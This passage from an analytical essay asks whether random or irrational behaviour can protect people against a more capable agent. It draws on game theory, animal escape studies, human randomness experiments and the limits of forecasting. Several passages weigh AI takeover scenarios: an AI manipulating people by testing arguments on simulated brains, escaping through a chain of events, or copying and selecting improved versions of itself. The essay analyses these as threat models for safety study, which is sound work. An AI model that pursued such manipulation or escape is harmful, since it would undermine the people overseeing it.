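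A pathogen can also adapt to its host's defences. After an infection, the immune system keeps cells that make antibodies, proteins that bind to particular parts of the pathogen. A virus such as influenza makes frequent errors when it copies its genes. Most of these errors damage the virus or do nothing, but occasionally one changes the part that an antibody binds to. That variant can infect people who would have resisted the original, so it spreads. This is why the World Health Organization reviews the composition of influenza vaccines twice a year.

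The same process makes drugs fail. If HIV infects ten million new cells a day in an untreated patient, and a particular mutation appears once in every 100,000 copies, about 100 newly infected cells a day carry that mutation. If the mutation makes the virus resistant to a drug, the resistant virus is present before treatment starts and takes over once the drug has killed off its competitors. Lamivudine given alone fails within weeks because a single mutation is enough to make the virus resistant.

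Doctors eventually used this arithmetic against the virus. If a patient takes three drugs at once, and each requires a different mutation to resist it, a virus with only one of the mutations still cannot multiply. A newly infected cell with one particular pair of the mutations would turn up about once in three years (10⁷ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.001 a day), and one with all three about once in 270,000 years. Real resistance is more complicated, particularly when patients miss doses, but combinations of three drugs turned HIV from a fatal infection into one people can live with for decades. Mutation and selection find single steps very quickly but are bad at finding several steps that only work together, and a planner can deliberately set a problem that requires several such steps.

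People eradicated smallpox through a vaccination campaign planned years ahead. The virus had killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, but it changed too slowly to escape the vaccine. It also infected no other animals and caused an obvious rash, so vaccinators could find each outbreak and immunise everyone around it. The last natural case was in 1977.

Intelligence isn't necessary for doing enormous harm, or for holding out against a much more intelligent species. But a population of viruses can do part of what intelligence does, which is to search for good moves. It produces billions of variants, and the ones that succeed against the host's defences multiply, though nothing in the process predicts which they will be. The immune system searches in a similar way, by mutating its antibody genes and multiplying the cells whose antibodies bind best. Much of the contest between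 virus and patient is therefore between two blind searches, and intelligence plays little part until someone develops a drug.

This offers little comfort to a person who hopes to beat a cleverer opponent by behaving at random. Mutations are random, but nearly all the viruses that carry a new one are no better off, and many are dead. The population succeeds because it can afford the losses and because selection keeps the rare improvement. Someone with one life and one bank account can't play that way. (A hare that dodges at random benefits for a different reason, because the dog can't anticipate its next turn.)

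### Agents that don't pay for brains in offspring

A computer program needs electricity and chips, but it doesn't need to develop a smaller gut or survive a childhood to become more capable. The rule about marginal benefit and cost still applies, but the costs are in money and the program's owner pays them. A guppy can grow a larger brain only from the food it eats, whereas a company that expects to profit from a more capable program can buy more computers. The rarity of clever animals is therefore hardly any evidence of how capable programs will become, or how much power they would gain from that capability. Training a program for one task might still make it worse at another, but researchers would have to measure such trade-offs in programs.

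Henrich's point about culture applies better to AI. An AI left to discover everything for itself would be in the position of Burke and Wills, however clever it was. But an AI trained on human writing starts with a large share of what people have written down, though without the skills that people pass on only by working together. Programs can also copy one another exactly, so a group of them needn't lose a skill when its best member disappears. But exact copying produces no improvements, so they would have to come from further training or deliberate changes.

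Software can also use the pathogens' method more easily than human bodies can. People take decades to produce a new generation and cannot accept losing most of their children. A program can make thousands of altered copies of itself, test them in an afternoon and delete all but the best. People can run such searches too, as the developers of chess programs do, provided they still control the computers.

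## Random behaviour as a defence against a better predictor

A player of rock, paper, scissors who chooses by rolling a die will win as often as she loses in the long run, however good her opponent is at prediction. Even an opponent who knows that she uses a die can't tell what she will play next. In 1928, John von Neumann proved a general version of this, the minimax theorem, for games in which two players have exactly opposed interests and a finite number of actions. The theorem is the strongest argument that unpredictability can protect a less capable agent.

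The theorem is about mixed strategies. A player with a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, such as a third each for rock, paper and scissors. Von Neumann showed that every such zero-sum game has a value, *v*. One player has a mixed strategy that gains at least *v* on average against anything the other does, and the other has a mixed strategy that gives away no more than *v* on average. If *A*(*x*, *y*) is the first player's average gain when the two players use the mixed strategies *x* and *y*, then

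max over *x* of [min over *y* of *A*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *A*(*x*, *y*)] = *v*.

In the left expression, the first player picks a mix and the second replies knowing it. In the middle one, the second player picks first. Going second can never hurt, so the first player does at least as well in the middle expression as in the left. Von Neumann showed that the two are equal once both players may randomise. A player with the right mix therefore loses nothing by announcing the probabilities in advance, provided each actual choice stays secret.

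The opponent's intelligence doesn't appear in this formula. A cleverer opponent is better at finding a damaging reply, but the expression on the left is already calculated for the most damaging one. So a player who uses the right mix gets at least the value of the game on average, however intelligent the opponent is.

This supports unpredictability more than irrationality. The player is in the same position as the commuter with the die. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that ideally rational players behave randomly in games whose solution is a mixed strategy.

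### A hare that can go left or right

Suppose a hare has to break left or right, and a dog has to guess which. The hare's chance of survival depends on both choices:

| | Dog guesses left | Dog guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Hare goes left | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Hare goes right | 0.6 | 0 |

Left is the better side for the hare, perhaps because the ground is firmer. But if it always goes left, a dog that has learnt this will catch it four times in five. If it always goes right, a dog that has learnt that will catch it every time.

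If the hare goes left with probability *p* and the dog guesses left, the hare survives with probability 0.2*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), which is 0.6 − 0.4*p*. If the dog guesses right, the hare survives with probability *p*. Raising *p* therefore lowers the hare's chance of survival when the dog guesses left and raises it when the dog guesses right, so the hare's worst-case chance is highest when the two probabilities are equal. That happens when 0.6 − 0.4*p* = *p*, or *p* = 3/7. The hare then has a 3/7 chance of survival, or about 43%, whichever way the dog guesses.

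The hare should go left slightly less than half the time, even though left is the better side, because a correct guess by the dog reduces the hare's chances by 0.8 on the left and by only 0.6 on the right. The dog's best strategy is to guess left five times in seven, which holds the hare's chances to the same 3/7.

A hare that tosses a coin is guaranteed only 0.4, which is what it gets against a dog that always guesses left. The shortfall from 3/7, about 0.03, is the coin-tosser's exploitability, meaning the most an opponent can gain against a strategy beyond the value of the game. A hare that always goes left has an exploitability of about 0.23. In this game, even crude randomness gives the hare most of the available protection.

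Now suppose the dog is much faster, so that every survival chance in the table is a tenth of what it was. Both sides of the hare's equation shrink by the same factor, so its best mix is still to go left with probability 3/7, but this now guarantees only a 3/70 chance of survival, or about 4%. Randomising still helps, since a hare that always goes left would survive only 2% of the time. It again removes the dog's advantage in prediction, but no choice of probabilities can remove its advantage in speed.

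The same applies to people guarding something. If an airport has eight equally attractive entrances and two patrols, an intruder who has learnt a fixed schedule gets in every time. If the guards draw lots each morning to decide which entrances to patrol, an intruder who has watched them for a year still meets a patrol one time in four. To stop him three times in four, they would need six patrols. For a similar reason, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program in 2007 to randomise their road checkpoints.

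### When the guarantee fails

The random choice has to stay hidden until the opponent can no longer respond to it. Most computer programs produce "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting number, and anyone who learns both can calculate every later choice. The random draw would no longer protect the airport if somebody emailed the week's results to the staff and an intruder could read the email. People who try to randomise in their heads tend to produce patterns that a good predictor can use.

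Random behaviour also helps only if the opponent cannot always wait to see the move before responding. If the dog is agile enough to watch the hare turn and still cover that side, it never has to guess, and the hare can do no better than always go left and survive 20% of the time. If the dog manages this in half of all chases and has to guess in the rest, the hare's best mix of left and right guarantees it about a 26% chance of survival. A program that reacts within milliseconds may therefore not need to predict what a person will do.

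Perfect play in chess doesn't require randomness, because each player sees the other's move before replying, so neither has to guess what the other has just played. If titotal had chosen his moves against Stockfish by rolling a die, he would mostly have played worse moves.

The player also needs roughly the right probabilities, and these may be hard to find. Two lines of algebra are enough for the hare's table, but poker takes far more work. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved a two-player form of the game with fixed bet sizes, using the equivalent of about 900 years of calculation on a single processor. The more capable side is likely to be better at finding a good mix of probabilities.

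Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that the weaker side must know the options and payoffs in the game. Suppose the dog discovers that it can wait at the hare's burrow, which leaves the hare a 30% chance of escaping whichever way it runs. The value of the game drops from 43% to 30%, and the hare can't recover the difference by randomising. A more capable opponent is more likely to find such an option, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover options missing from the weaker side's table.

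Finally, the guarantee is only an average. A hare with a 3/7 chance of surviving each chase survives five in a row about once in 70 attempts, so even the best mix may leave poor odds for a side that must win every time.

### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

A football penalty fits these conditions well. The ball reaches the goal in about a third of a second, so the goalkeeper usually has to pick a side before seeing where it is going. The economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches for *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003). He sorted them by whether the kicker and the goalkeeper each chose the kicker's natural side, which is the left for a right-footed kicker. Kickers who aimed at their natural side scored about 93% of the time when the goalkeeper went the other way and 70% when he guessed correctly. For kicks to the other side, the figures were 95%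 and 58%.

Solving these figures the same way as the hare's gives a best mix for each player. Kickers should choose their natural side 61.5% of the time, and they chose it 60.0% of the time. Goalkeepers should choose it 58.0% of the time and did so 57.7% of the time. Palacios-Huerta also looked at 42 players with many recorded penalties. Most did about equally well on either side, as they should if their opponents were mixing correctly, and he found no sign that a player's choices depended on his earlier ones. Players often wait weeks between penalties, which may have made them less likely to react to the last one.

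*Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), by Mark Walker and John Wooders, studied ten important professional tennis matches and divided the points into 40 groups according to who was serving and from which side of the court. Within these groups, servers won about as often when they aimed left as when they aimed right, and the differences were no larger than chance would produce. However, they switched direction too often for their choices to be random, so a receiver who noticed this could guess correctly slightly more than half the time.

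Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders later examined nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's win rates were very close to the theory's predictions, and women's were somewhat less close. Higher-ranked players came closer than lower-ranked ones. These studies are good evidence that experienced people can approach the right probabilities in a game they know very well. They don't test how people would do against a far better predictor, because professional players face opponents of broadly similar ability. A machine with data on every serve could still exploit small patterns that no human receiver does.

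### Chimpanzees at a touch screen

In one laboratory game, chimpanzees came even closer to the theory than people. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) had chimpanzee mothers play against their children. Each animal pressed left or right on a touch screen. One, the Matcher, won food if both chose the same side, and the other, the Mismatcher, won if they chose different sides.

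The researchers used three versions of the game with different rewards for the Matcher. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, and the equilibrium of these games is hard to guess. When the Matcher's rewards change, the Matcher should still choose each side half the time, but the Mismatcher should change its behaviour even though its own rewards stay the same. If a match on the left is worth four times as much to the Matcher as a match on the right, the Mismatcher should go right four times in five, because otherwise the Matcher would have a reason to favour one side.

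In equilibrium, the Mismatchers would choose the right-hand option 50%, 75% and 80% of the time in the three versions of the game. The chimpanzees in that role chose it 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. Two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Bossou, a village in Guinea, played the third version, which economists call the inspection game. Their choices differed from the equilibrium frequencies by an average of about 13 percentage points, compared with 2 for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees had played for longer, but their choices were still closer to equilibrium when the researchers compared only the first 400 rounds.

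A player can choose each side at the right frequency and still be easy to predict. Someone who strictly alternates left and right, for example, chooses each side half the time. Martin and colleagues fitted a model that forecast each choice from the opponent's earlier ones, and it worked much better on the chimpanzees than on the people. They had already excluded a quarter of the chimpanzees' sessions, in which an animal had hardly ever changed sides. The chimpanzees seem to have reached the right frequencies by reacting strongly to their opponent's recent choices, and an opponent who understood this could have exploited it.

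Only the first version of the game is zero-sum. In the inspection game, a Mismatcher that goes right 80% of the time relies on the Matcher wanting the larger reward on the left. A Matcher that cared only about making it lose could always go right, and the Mismatcher would win only one round in five. Tossing a coin would win it half the rounds on average, whatever the Matcher did. So outside zero-sum games, the equilibrium mix and the safest mix can be quite different, and the safest mix is the relevant one against a hostile and more capable opponent. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe a proposal by the computer scientist Sam Ganzfried to balance the two according to how likely the opponent is to be rational.

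### Animals that flee erratically

In 1970, the biologists D. A. Humphries and P. M. Driver gave the name "protean", after the shape-changing Greek god Proteus, to movement that is too irregular for a predator to predict in detail. They argued that such movement makes it harder for a predator to take a short cut to where its prey is heading, and to learn from one hunt how to do better in the next. Some animals zigzag only when they have noticed a predator, while many flies and butterflies fly irregularly all the time, which may protect them from attackers they haven't noticed.

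Moths provide a well-known example. Many have ears that pick up the ultrasonic calls of bats. When a call is faint, the moth usually turns and flies away, but when the bat is close, the moth loops, tumbles or dives. Kenneth Roeder and Asher Treat watched 402 encounters between wild bats and moths in the early 1960s. They estimated that for every 100 moths that survived after reacting, only 60 would have survived without reacting. This shows that evasion works, but not whether being unpredictable helps, because a moth that always dropped straight to the ground might have done just as well.

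Animals rarely flee in a completely random direction, because some directions would take them straight towards the predator. Domenici, Booth and colleagues (2008), in *Cockroaches Keep Predators Guessing by Using Preferred Escape Trajectories*, startled five cockroaches with puffs of air, 431 times in all. The insects mostly ran at about 90, 120, 150 or 180 degrees from the source of the puff, where 180 degrees is directly away. Another 86 cockroaches, each startled once, showed the same pattern. Choosing among a few good directions keeps a cockroach from running at the predator, and still leaves the predator unsure which way it will go. An optimal mixed strategy likewise often gives the worst actions zero probability.

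Another explanation for such patterns does not involve unpredictability. Kawabata, Akada and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model*, recorded 264 escapes by 23 red sea bream from a dummy predator. Their model calculates which direction gives the fish the most time to spare, given how long it takes to turn and how far the predator lunges. Two quite different directions can be almost equally good, and the fish did favour two main directions, at about 120–130 and 170–180 degrees. With other settings, the model produces patterns like those of insects and frogs. Paolo Domenici, who led the cockroach study, co-wrote the paper.

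The two explanations are compatible. If two directions are about equally safe, choosing between them at random adds very little risk for an animal and may confuse the predator. But variety alone isn't evidence that evolution favoured unpredictability. Domenici, Blagburn and Bacon (2011) note in *Animal escapology I* that, across species, animals turn away from a threat only about 50–90% of the time. Some of the turns towards it may help by surprising the predator, and others may be mistakes.

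### Hunting artificial prey

Researchers can test whether unpredictability itself helps by using artificial prey, which let them vary it while keeping everything else the same. In an early experiment by Jones, Jackson and Ruxton (2011), people hunting dots on a screen found them harder to catch when the dots' random turns covered a wide range of angles rather than a narrow one. *Behavioral anatomy of a hunt* describes a later study by Chang and colleagues, in which unpredictable movement did more to protect prey in dense groups.

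In *Unpredictable movement as an anti-predator strategy*, Richardson, Dickinson and colleagues asked 40 students in virtual-reality headsets to keep a small circle on a flying black ball by moving their heads. The ball moved in 27 different ways, depending on how fixed or random its speed, the angle of its turns and the distance between turns were. More complicated paths were harder to follow, but balls with no randomness, which typically flew in spirals, were as hard to follow as balls with everything random. A formula can easily predict a spiral, but people evidently can't do so in ten seconds. A machine probably could, so this protection might disappear against a more capable pursuer.

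A ball whose speed varied randomly between 1 and 3 metres per second was easier to track than one that always flew at 3, regardless of how it turned. Random turns, which didn't slow the ball down, helped most when it flew at a constant high speed, and this combination was the prey's best defence.

Those hunters were people who only had to aim. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022), in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, used 28 blue acaras, a fish that hunts guppies. A robot under the tank used magnets to move artificial prey, which fled when the fish came within 27 centimetres. Each fish hunted it 20 times. For some fish, the prey always fled at the same angle, and for the others the angle was random each time.

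Fish facing predictable prey adjusted their speed before the prey moved, swimming faster when they expected it to flee directly away. Fish facing random prey couldn't anticipate its direction, so they approached at an intermediate speed and accelerated harder once the chase began if the prey fled sideways or towards them. On average they caught it just as quickly, so fleeing in a random direction gave the prey no measurable benefit.

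We should expect this when the opponent can react after the random choice. The robot prey fled fairly slowly, at about 16 centimetres per second, and kept going in a straight line after its first turn, so a fish that guessed wrong had time to correct itself. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou point out that random escape might work better against a predator that strikes from ambush and can't change course. Prey can also keep turning. Herbert-Read, Ward and colleagues, in *Escape path complexity and its context dependency in Pacific blue-eyes (Pseudomugil signifer)*, found that small fish swam more complicated paths for at least ten seconds after an attack, which would force a pursuer to keep correcting.

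Limited evidence from real hunts is consistent with the theory. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Combes and others of dragonflies attacking fruit flies. The flies rarely reacted to an attack, but their ordinary erratic turns caused more of the dragonflies' failures than deliberate evasion did.

### What dodging costs

Prey that zigzag lose ground because their path is longer, and turning, braking and accelerating all take energy. In a chase over open ground, turning too early also lets the predator cut the corner. *Mass enhances speed but diminishes turn capacity in terrestrial pursuit predators* therefore suggests that natural selection should favour random turns just before the predator gets dangerously close. A gazelle with a long lead over a lion should run straight. Richardson and colleagues note that prey chased by several predators at once often make few turns or none,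 since turning away from one predator may take them towards another.

Homing pigeons may also use extra energy to fly unpredictably, even when nothing is chasing them. In *Fine-scale changes in speed and altitude suggest protean movements*, Garde, Wilson and colleagues (2021) analysed 29 solo flights and found that a pigeon's speed varied by about 10 metres per second within a flight, around an average of 20, and that it kept climbing and descending. They had expected a fairly steady speed and height, which would have saved energy. A light aircraft carrying the same instruments along part of the route flew much more evenly, so faulty readings don't explain the variation. Garde and colleagues suggest that the birds were making themselves harder for hawks and falcons to intercept. This is only a guess, because the study didn't measure whether steadier pigeons get caught more often.

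Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability*, measured unpredictability more directly in desert rodents. They compared jerboas, which hop on two legs, with jirds, which run on four. Their measure was entropy, which for a list of possible moves with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …).

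Entropy is zero when one move is certain and highest when all are equally likely. During simulated attacks, both jerboa species followed less predictable paths than the jirds, although for one of the jerboa species the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. Owls and snakes hunt these animals by striking where they expect them to be, which is when an unpredictable leap should be most useful. The jerboas also spent more time in the open, which Moore and colleagues took as a sign that they were better at escaping, although nobody counted how many jerboas and jirds the owls caught.

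Higher entropy doesn't always mean better protection. The hare that tosses a coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options. The hare that goes left with probability 3/7 has an entropy of about 0.985 bits, so it is slightly more predictable, but it is safer against a dog that knows its habits. Being hard to predict helps an animal survive only as far as the options it chooses among are good ones.

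### Unpredictability among primates

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller extended the theory to primates in 1997. A monkey's main rivals are other monkeys, which are good at anticipating what it will do. Miller argued that as primates got better at predicting one another, selection favoured those that could be unpredictable when it helped them in fights, play and courtship. He suggested that human creativity may have grown partly out of this ability to behave randomly.

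If he is right, primates should become less predictable when a rival starts to exploit their habits. Rhesus monkeys did so in an experiment described in *Neural correlates of economic game playing*. The monkeys played against a computer in a game like the chimpanzees' first one. At first the computer chose at random, and the monkeys favoured one side. This did not make them win less often, because every choice does equally well against a random opponent. When the computer began to exploit their preference, they switched to choosing each side about half the time. But they still tended to repeat a choice that had won and change one that had lost. Once the computer exploited that habit too, they partly dropped it.

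The experiment supports Miller's idea that primates can adjust how predictable they are, though it can't show that the ability evolved for that purpose. The monkeys dropped each pattern only after the computer had been using it to beat them. That works for an animal playing many rounds for small rewards, but someone who meets a much better predictor only once won't find out which habit gave them away until they have lost.

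## How well a more capable agent can predict people

Irrational behaviour protects people against a better predictor only if the predictor can't forecast it, and much human irrationality is easy to forecast. People who want to be unpredictable seldom have a die to hand, so they make up random choices in their heads. Angelike and Musch (2024) note in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* that psychologists broadly agree such choices fall into patterns, which make them easier to predict.

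### People trying to be random

In *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012) asked 20 students to produce 300 digits from 1 to 9 in random order, one per second, and again after a seven-minute rest. A program then used the patterns in one sequence to guess each digit of the other from the digits just before it. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Using the previous seven digits, the program was right 27% of the time on average, and its best result for a single student was 46%.

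The patterns also differ from person to person. *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation* (Schulz, Baier and colleagues, 2021) compared sequences from 115 people. Given one pair of sequences by the same person and one pair by two different people, its method would rate the same-person pair as more alike about 96% of the time. People's habits stayed the same over a week, so an opponent with old records of somebody's choices could probably still use them.

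People are too regular when they try to be random, even though their behaviour is noisier than it should be in tasks that call for accuracy. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* that both faults have the same cause. They propose that the mind comes up with possibilities by moving from one to another nearby, and tends to keep going in the same direction. If they are right, trying harder to be random won't help much.

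Machines have exploited such habits since the 1950s, when David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built one that played matching pennies. This is the chimpanzees' first game with heads and tails in place of left and right. The machine tracked what people did after winning or losing and after repeating or changing their choice. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or about 53%, far more than luck would explain over so many rounds.

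Modern programs do better and are only slightly more complex. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) paid 52 students to play 300 rounds each against a program that combined several simple predictors. One predictor used only the last round, another the last two, and so on up to five (or ten, for some students). In each round, the program followed whichever predictor had scored best recently. It beat more than 95% of the students. Against one student, it won 198 rounds, drew 55 and lost 47.

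That student was unusually easy to beat. Among the 11 students whose scores Wang and colleagues list in full, the program's average lead was about 36 points, counting one point for each win and minus one for each loss. If a third of the rounds were draws, that is about 118 wins to 82. A student who chose moves by rolling a die would have broken even on average. Paying people more doesn't remove every habit. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* reports that in one experiment, changing the value of a win affected how often players repeated a winning move, but not how often they switched after losing.

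An opponent who knows nothing about the particular player has a much smaller advantage. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) analysed more than 60,000 runs of five throws from many players. Even predicting the fifth throw from what usually followed the same four throws reduced the prediction error by only about half a per cent, compared with giving every throw a one-in-three chance. That converts roughly to guessing right at most 40% of the time instead of 33%. People's different habits mostly cancel out when researchers pool their throws, so a more capable agent needs records of the person it is facing.

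AI systems can also be too predictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had language models play rock, paper, scissors against a program that had access to each model's probability of making each move. Aligned models, which have had extra training to behave as people want, did worse than the base models they were built from because they tended to favour one move too heavily. But an AI can avoid this by using a random-number generator, just as a person can by rolling a die.

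### Beating a bias without seeing the score

Someone with a consistent bias can lose badly even to a player who knows very little. In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz (2024) consider a player who doesn't know which actions beat which, never finds out whether she has won, and sees only what her opponent does. The opponent knows the rules of the game but always follows the same biased strategy. For several such biases, Blum and Dutz prove that she can learn to win nearly every round.

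Suppose a player's opponent believes in the gambler's fallacy, so he expects her to choose whichever action she has used least and plays whatever beats it. In rock, paper, scissors, she can start by playing rock, then paper, then scissors. In round 3 he expects scissors, the only action she hasn't used, so he plays rock, and she learns that rock beats scissors. She then plays paper, scissors and rock. In round 6 he expects rock, so he plays paper, and she learns that paper beats rock. She plays rock and paper in rounds 7 and 8, which leaves scissors as her least used action. From round 9 on, he plays rock every time because he expects scissors, and she beats him with paper for as long as he keeps expecting it.

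For a game with *n* possible actions, Blum and Dutz prove these limits on how many rounds she can fail to win:

| The opponent's habit | Rounds she may fail to win | With three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plays what beats her last action | *n* + 1 | 4 |
| Plays what beats her least-used action | 3*n* − 1 | 8 |
| Repeats an action after a win, moves to the next one after a loss or draw | 2*n*² − 2*n* + 1 | 13 |

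Some habits take much longer to exploit. If the opponent always plays the action that would have done best against all her past moves, the limit grows roughly as 3*ⁿ* + *n*⁴ log(*nr*) for *n* actions and *r* rounds. With ten actions, her learning phase alone would take nearly 30,000 rounds.

Blum and Dutz also give a general limit on how many mistakes the player makes when predicting her opponent. She lists every combination of a possible payoff table and a possible biased strategy, and predicts whatever most of them predict. After each round she crosses out the combinations that were wrong. Every mistake removes at least half of the remaining combinations, so the number of mistakes can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the original number of combinations. With about 3^(*n*²) payoff tables and *S* strategies, this limit is on the order of *n*² + log *S*. For three actions and six possible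 ways of breaking ties, there are about 118,000 combinations, so she makes at most 16 mistakes.

Perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that the more capable agent wins, because it also has to learn which action beats the predicted one. An opponent who always plays the same action is predictable but gives the agent no clue about how to beat him. The agent also can't tell an opponent who always picks the best reply to its last action from one who always picks the worst reply in a game with wins and losses reversed.

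These results depend on strong assumptions. The game must be symmetric and zero-sum, with only wins, draws and losses, and each action must beat at least one other and lose to at least one other. She must also know the opponent's bias, or have a list of possible biases that includes it. Most importantly, the opponent must never act randomly or change his strategy, however long he has been losing. Real people would eventually notice that they were losing, as the rhesus monkeys did.

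Blum and Dutz leave biased strategies with a random element for future work. In rock, paper, scissors, the minimax theorem implies that no opponent can exploit a player who throws completely at random, but adding a little randomness to a biased strategy only reduces the bias. Someone who follows a predictable rule in six rounds out of ten and throws at random in the rest would still lose about 73% of rounds to an opponent who knew the rule, and win only 13%.

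### Programs that learn from human choices

Outside such games, a predictor can learn people's biases from records of what they have done, even though it doesn't start with a list of possible biases. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) by further training a language model on more than ten million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people it had not seen before better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. On average (a geometric mean), it gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models.

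Critics doubt that Centaur thinks as people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could repeat 256 digits in a memory test where people usually manage about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions to require one particular answer every time, Centaur often still gave the answers people had given under the original instructions. It had apparently learnt patterns in the answers without making much use of the task instructions.

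Good forecasts are useful to a rival even if they don't come from a realistic model of the mind. But a model that doesn't use the instructions may well fail when the situation changes, and a real conflict would differ a lot from a psychology experiment. The volunteers also had no reason to hide what they were going to do.

Forecasting world events is a different skill. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly compares forecasts by people and language models. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101. Extending the models' rate of improvement suggested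 that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, give or take a year or so. In summer 2025, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth in a forecasting tournament with several hundred entrants.

These results are about a year old, and AI models have become much more capable since. If the models have caught up, that would still fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people. Only a clear lead would refute it, and nobody knows how much better than the best human forecasters it is possible to be.

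### One person, a crowd and a single event

Individual unpredictability does little to stop an agent from predicting a crowd. Suppose 10,000 commuters each have a 60% chance of taking the train tomorrow, independently of one another. The best guess about any one of them is wrong 40% of the time, but the number who take the train will almost certainly be within 150 of 6,000. That total may be all an agent needs if it wants to know how many people will panic, buy its product or obey an order.

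This averaging works less well when people copy one another. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment with over 14,000 visitors to a music website. Some visitors belonged to one of eight separate groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each of 48 little-known songs. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. Even a forecaster who knew everyone's taste perfectly would have had trouble predicting the hits.

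Predicting how one person's life will go is harder still. In a 2020 study by Salganik and colleagues, 160 teams used detailed data on more than 4,000 American families, going back to the birth of a child, to predict how each family would be doing when the child was 15. The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in school grades, and even less for some other outcomes, such as whether a parent would lose their job. They were barely better than a simple formula with four variables. Better data might help a more capable agent, but it would have to get them first. The same people are highly predictable in other ways, since nearly all of them stop at red lights and go home at night.

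Forecasters can't rely on averages when predicting a single historical event. In June 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped close to Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke. A well-informed observer might have thought a European war likely within ten years, but nobody could have forecast that wrong turn a year ahead. A plan might therefore have been able to rely on a war starting at some point, but not on the driver's mistake.

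### Pinball and the limits of forecasting

Some things are impossible to forecast for long, however intelligent the forecaster. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) shows this for a game on a frictionless table, where the player tries to keep a ball bouncing between three round disks for as many bounces as possible. The ball's path follows simple geometry, but each bounce magnifies any error in its position.

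Let the disks have radius *R* and be at least a distance *L* apart. If the ball arrives a small distance *ε* to one side of its expected path, it hits the disk at a point where the surface is tilted differently, by an angle of at least *ε*/*R*. Reflection doubles that, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least 2*ε*/*R*. By the time it reaches the next disk, it is off course by at least (2*L*/*R*)*ε*. After *N* bounces, the error is at least

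*ε*(2*L*/*R*)*ᴺ*.

For disks with a radius of 2 cm that are 5 cm apart, the error grows fivefold with each bounce. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, more than the radius of a disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely without making its speed less certain, so Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the game for more than 12 bounces.

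Systems in which small errors grow exponentially like this are called chaotic. Predicting each extra bounce requires five times the precision. An observer who measures the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after about four bounces, and measuring a million times more precisely would add only eight or nine more. A more capable agent can still forecast better, but with diminishing returns.

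Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* extends the argument from pinball to more important systems. After about ten days, weather simulations do worse than historical averages for the same place. The brain may be partly chaotic too. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically, with errors that typically grow substantially in under a second. If the brain is partly chaotic, even a nearly perfect copy of someone's brain would soon behave differently from the original, so an AI couldn't find a way to manipulate that person by trying thousands of arguments on a simulated copy.

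This probably rules out some of the more extravagant scenarios, such as an AI saying one carefully chosen sentence that leads, through a chain of events, to its escape years later. It is weaker evidence that people are hard to manipulate. Con artists succeed without simulating their victims' brains, and AI Impacts accepts that rules of thumb about human behaviour may be the best predictor available. Wang and colleagues' program was able to exploit patterns in people's choices, so chaos in the brain evidently doesn't make those choices random.

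### Does a long horizon remove the advantage?

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that intelligence helps less the further ahead one has to plan. A sophisticated forecaster can do much better than a simple one over a short period, but over a long period the world becomes so uncertain that both do about as well as a rule of thumb. They therefore expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. In a struggle with an AI that had long-term plans, people would also have the help of AI systems built for short-term tasks. The relevant contest is between a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and one run entirely by AI.

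Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army test scores as evidence that the jobs with the longest horizons need the least cognitive ability. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man and lawyers and judges about 0.9, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 and mayors 0.6.

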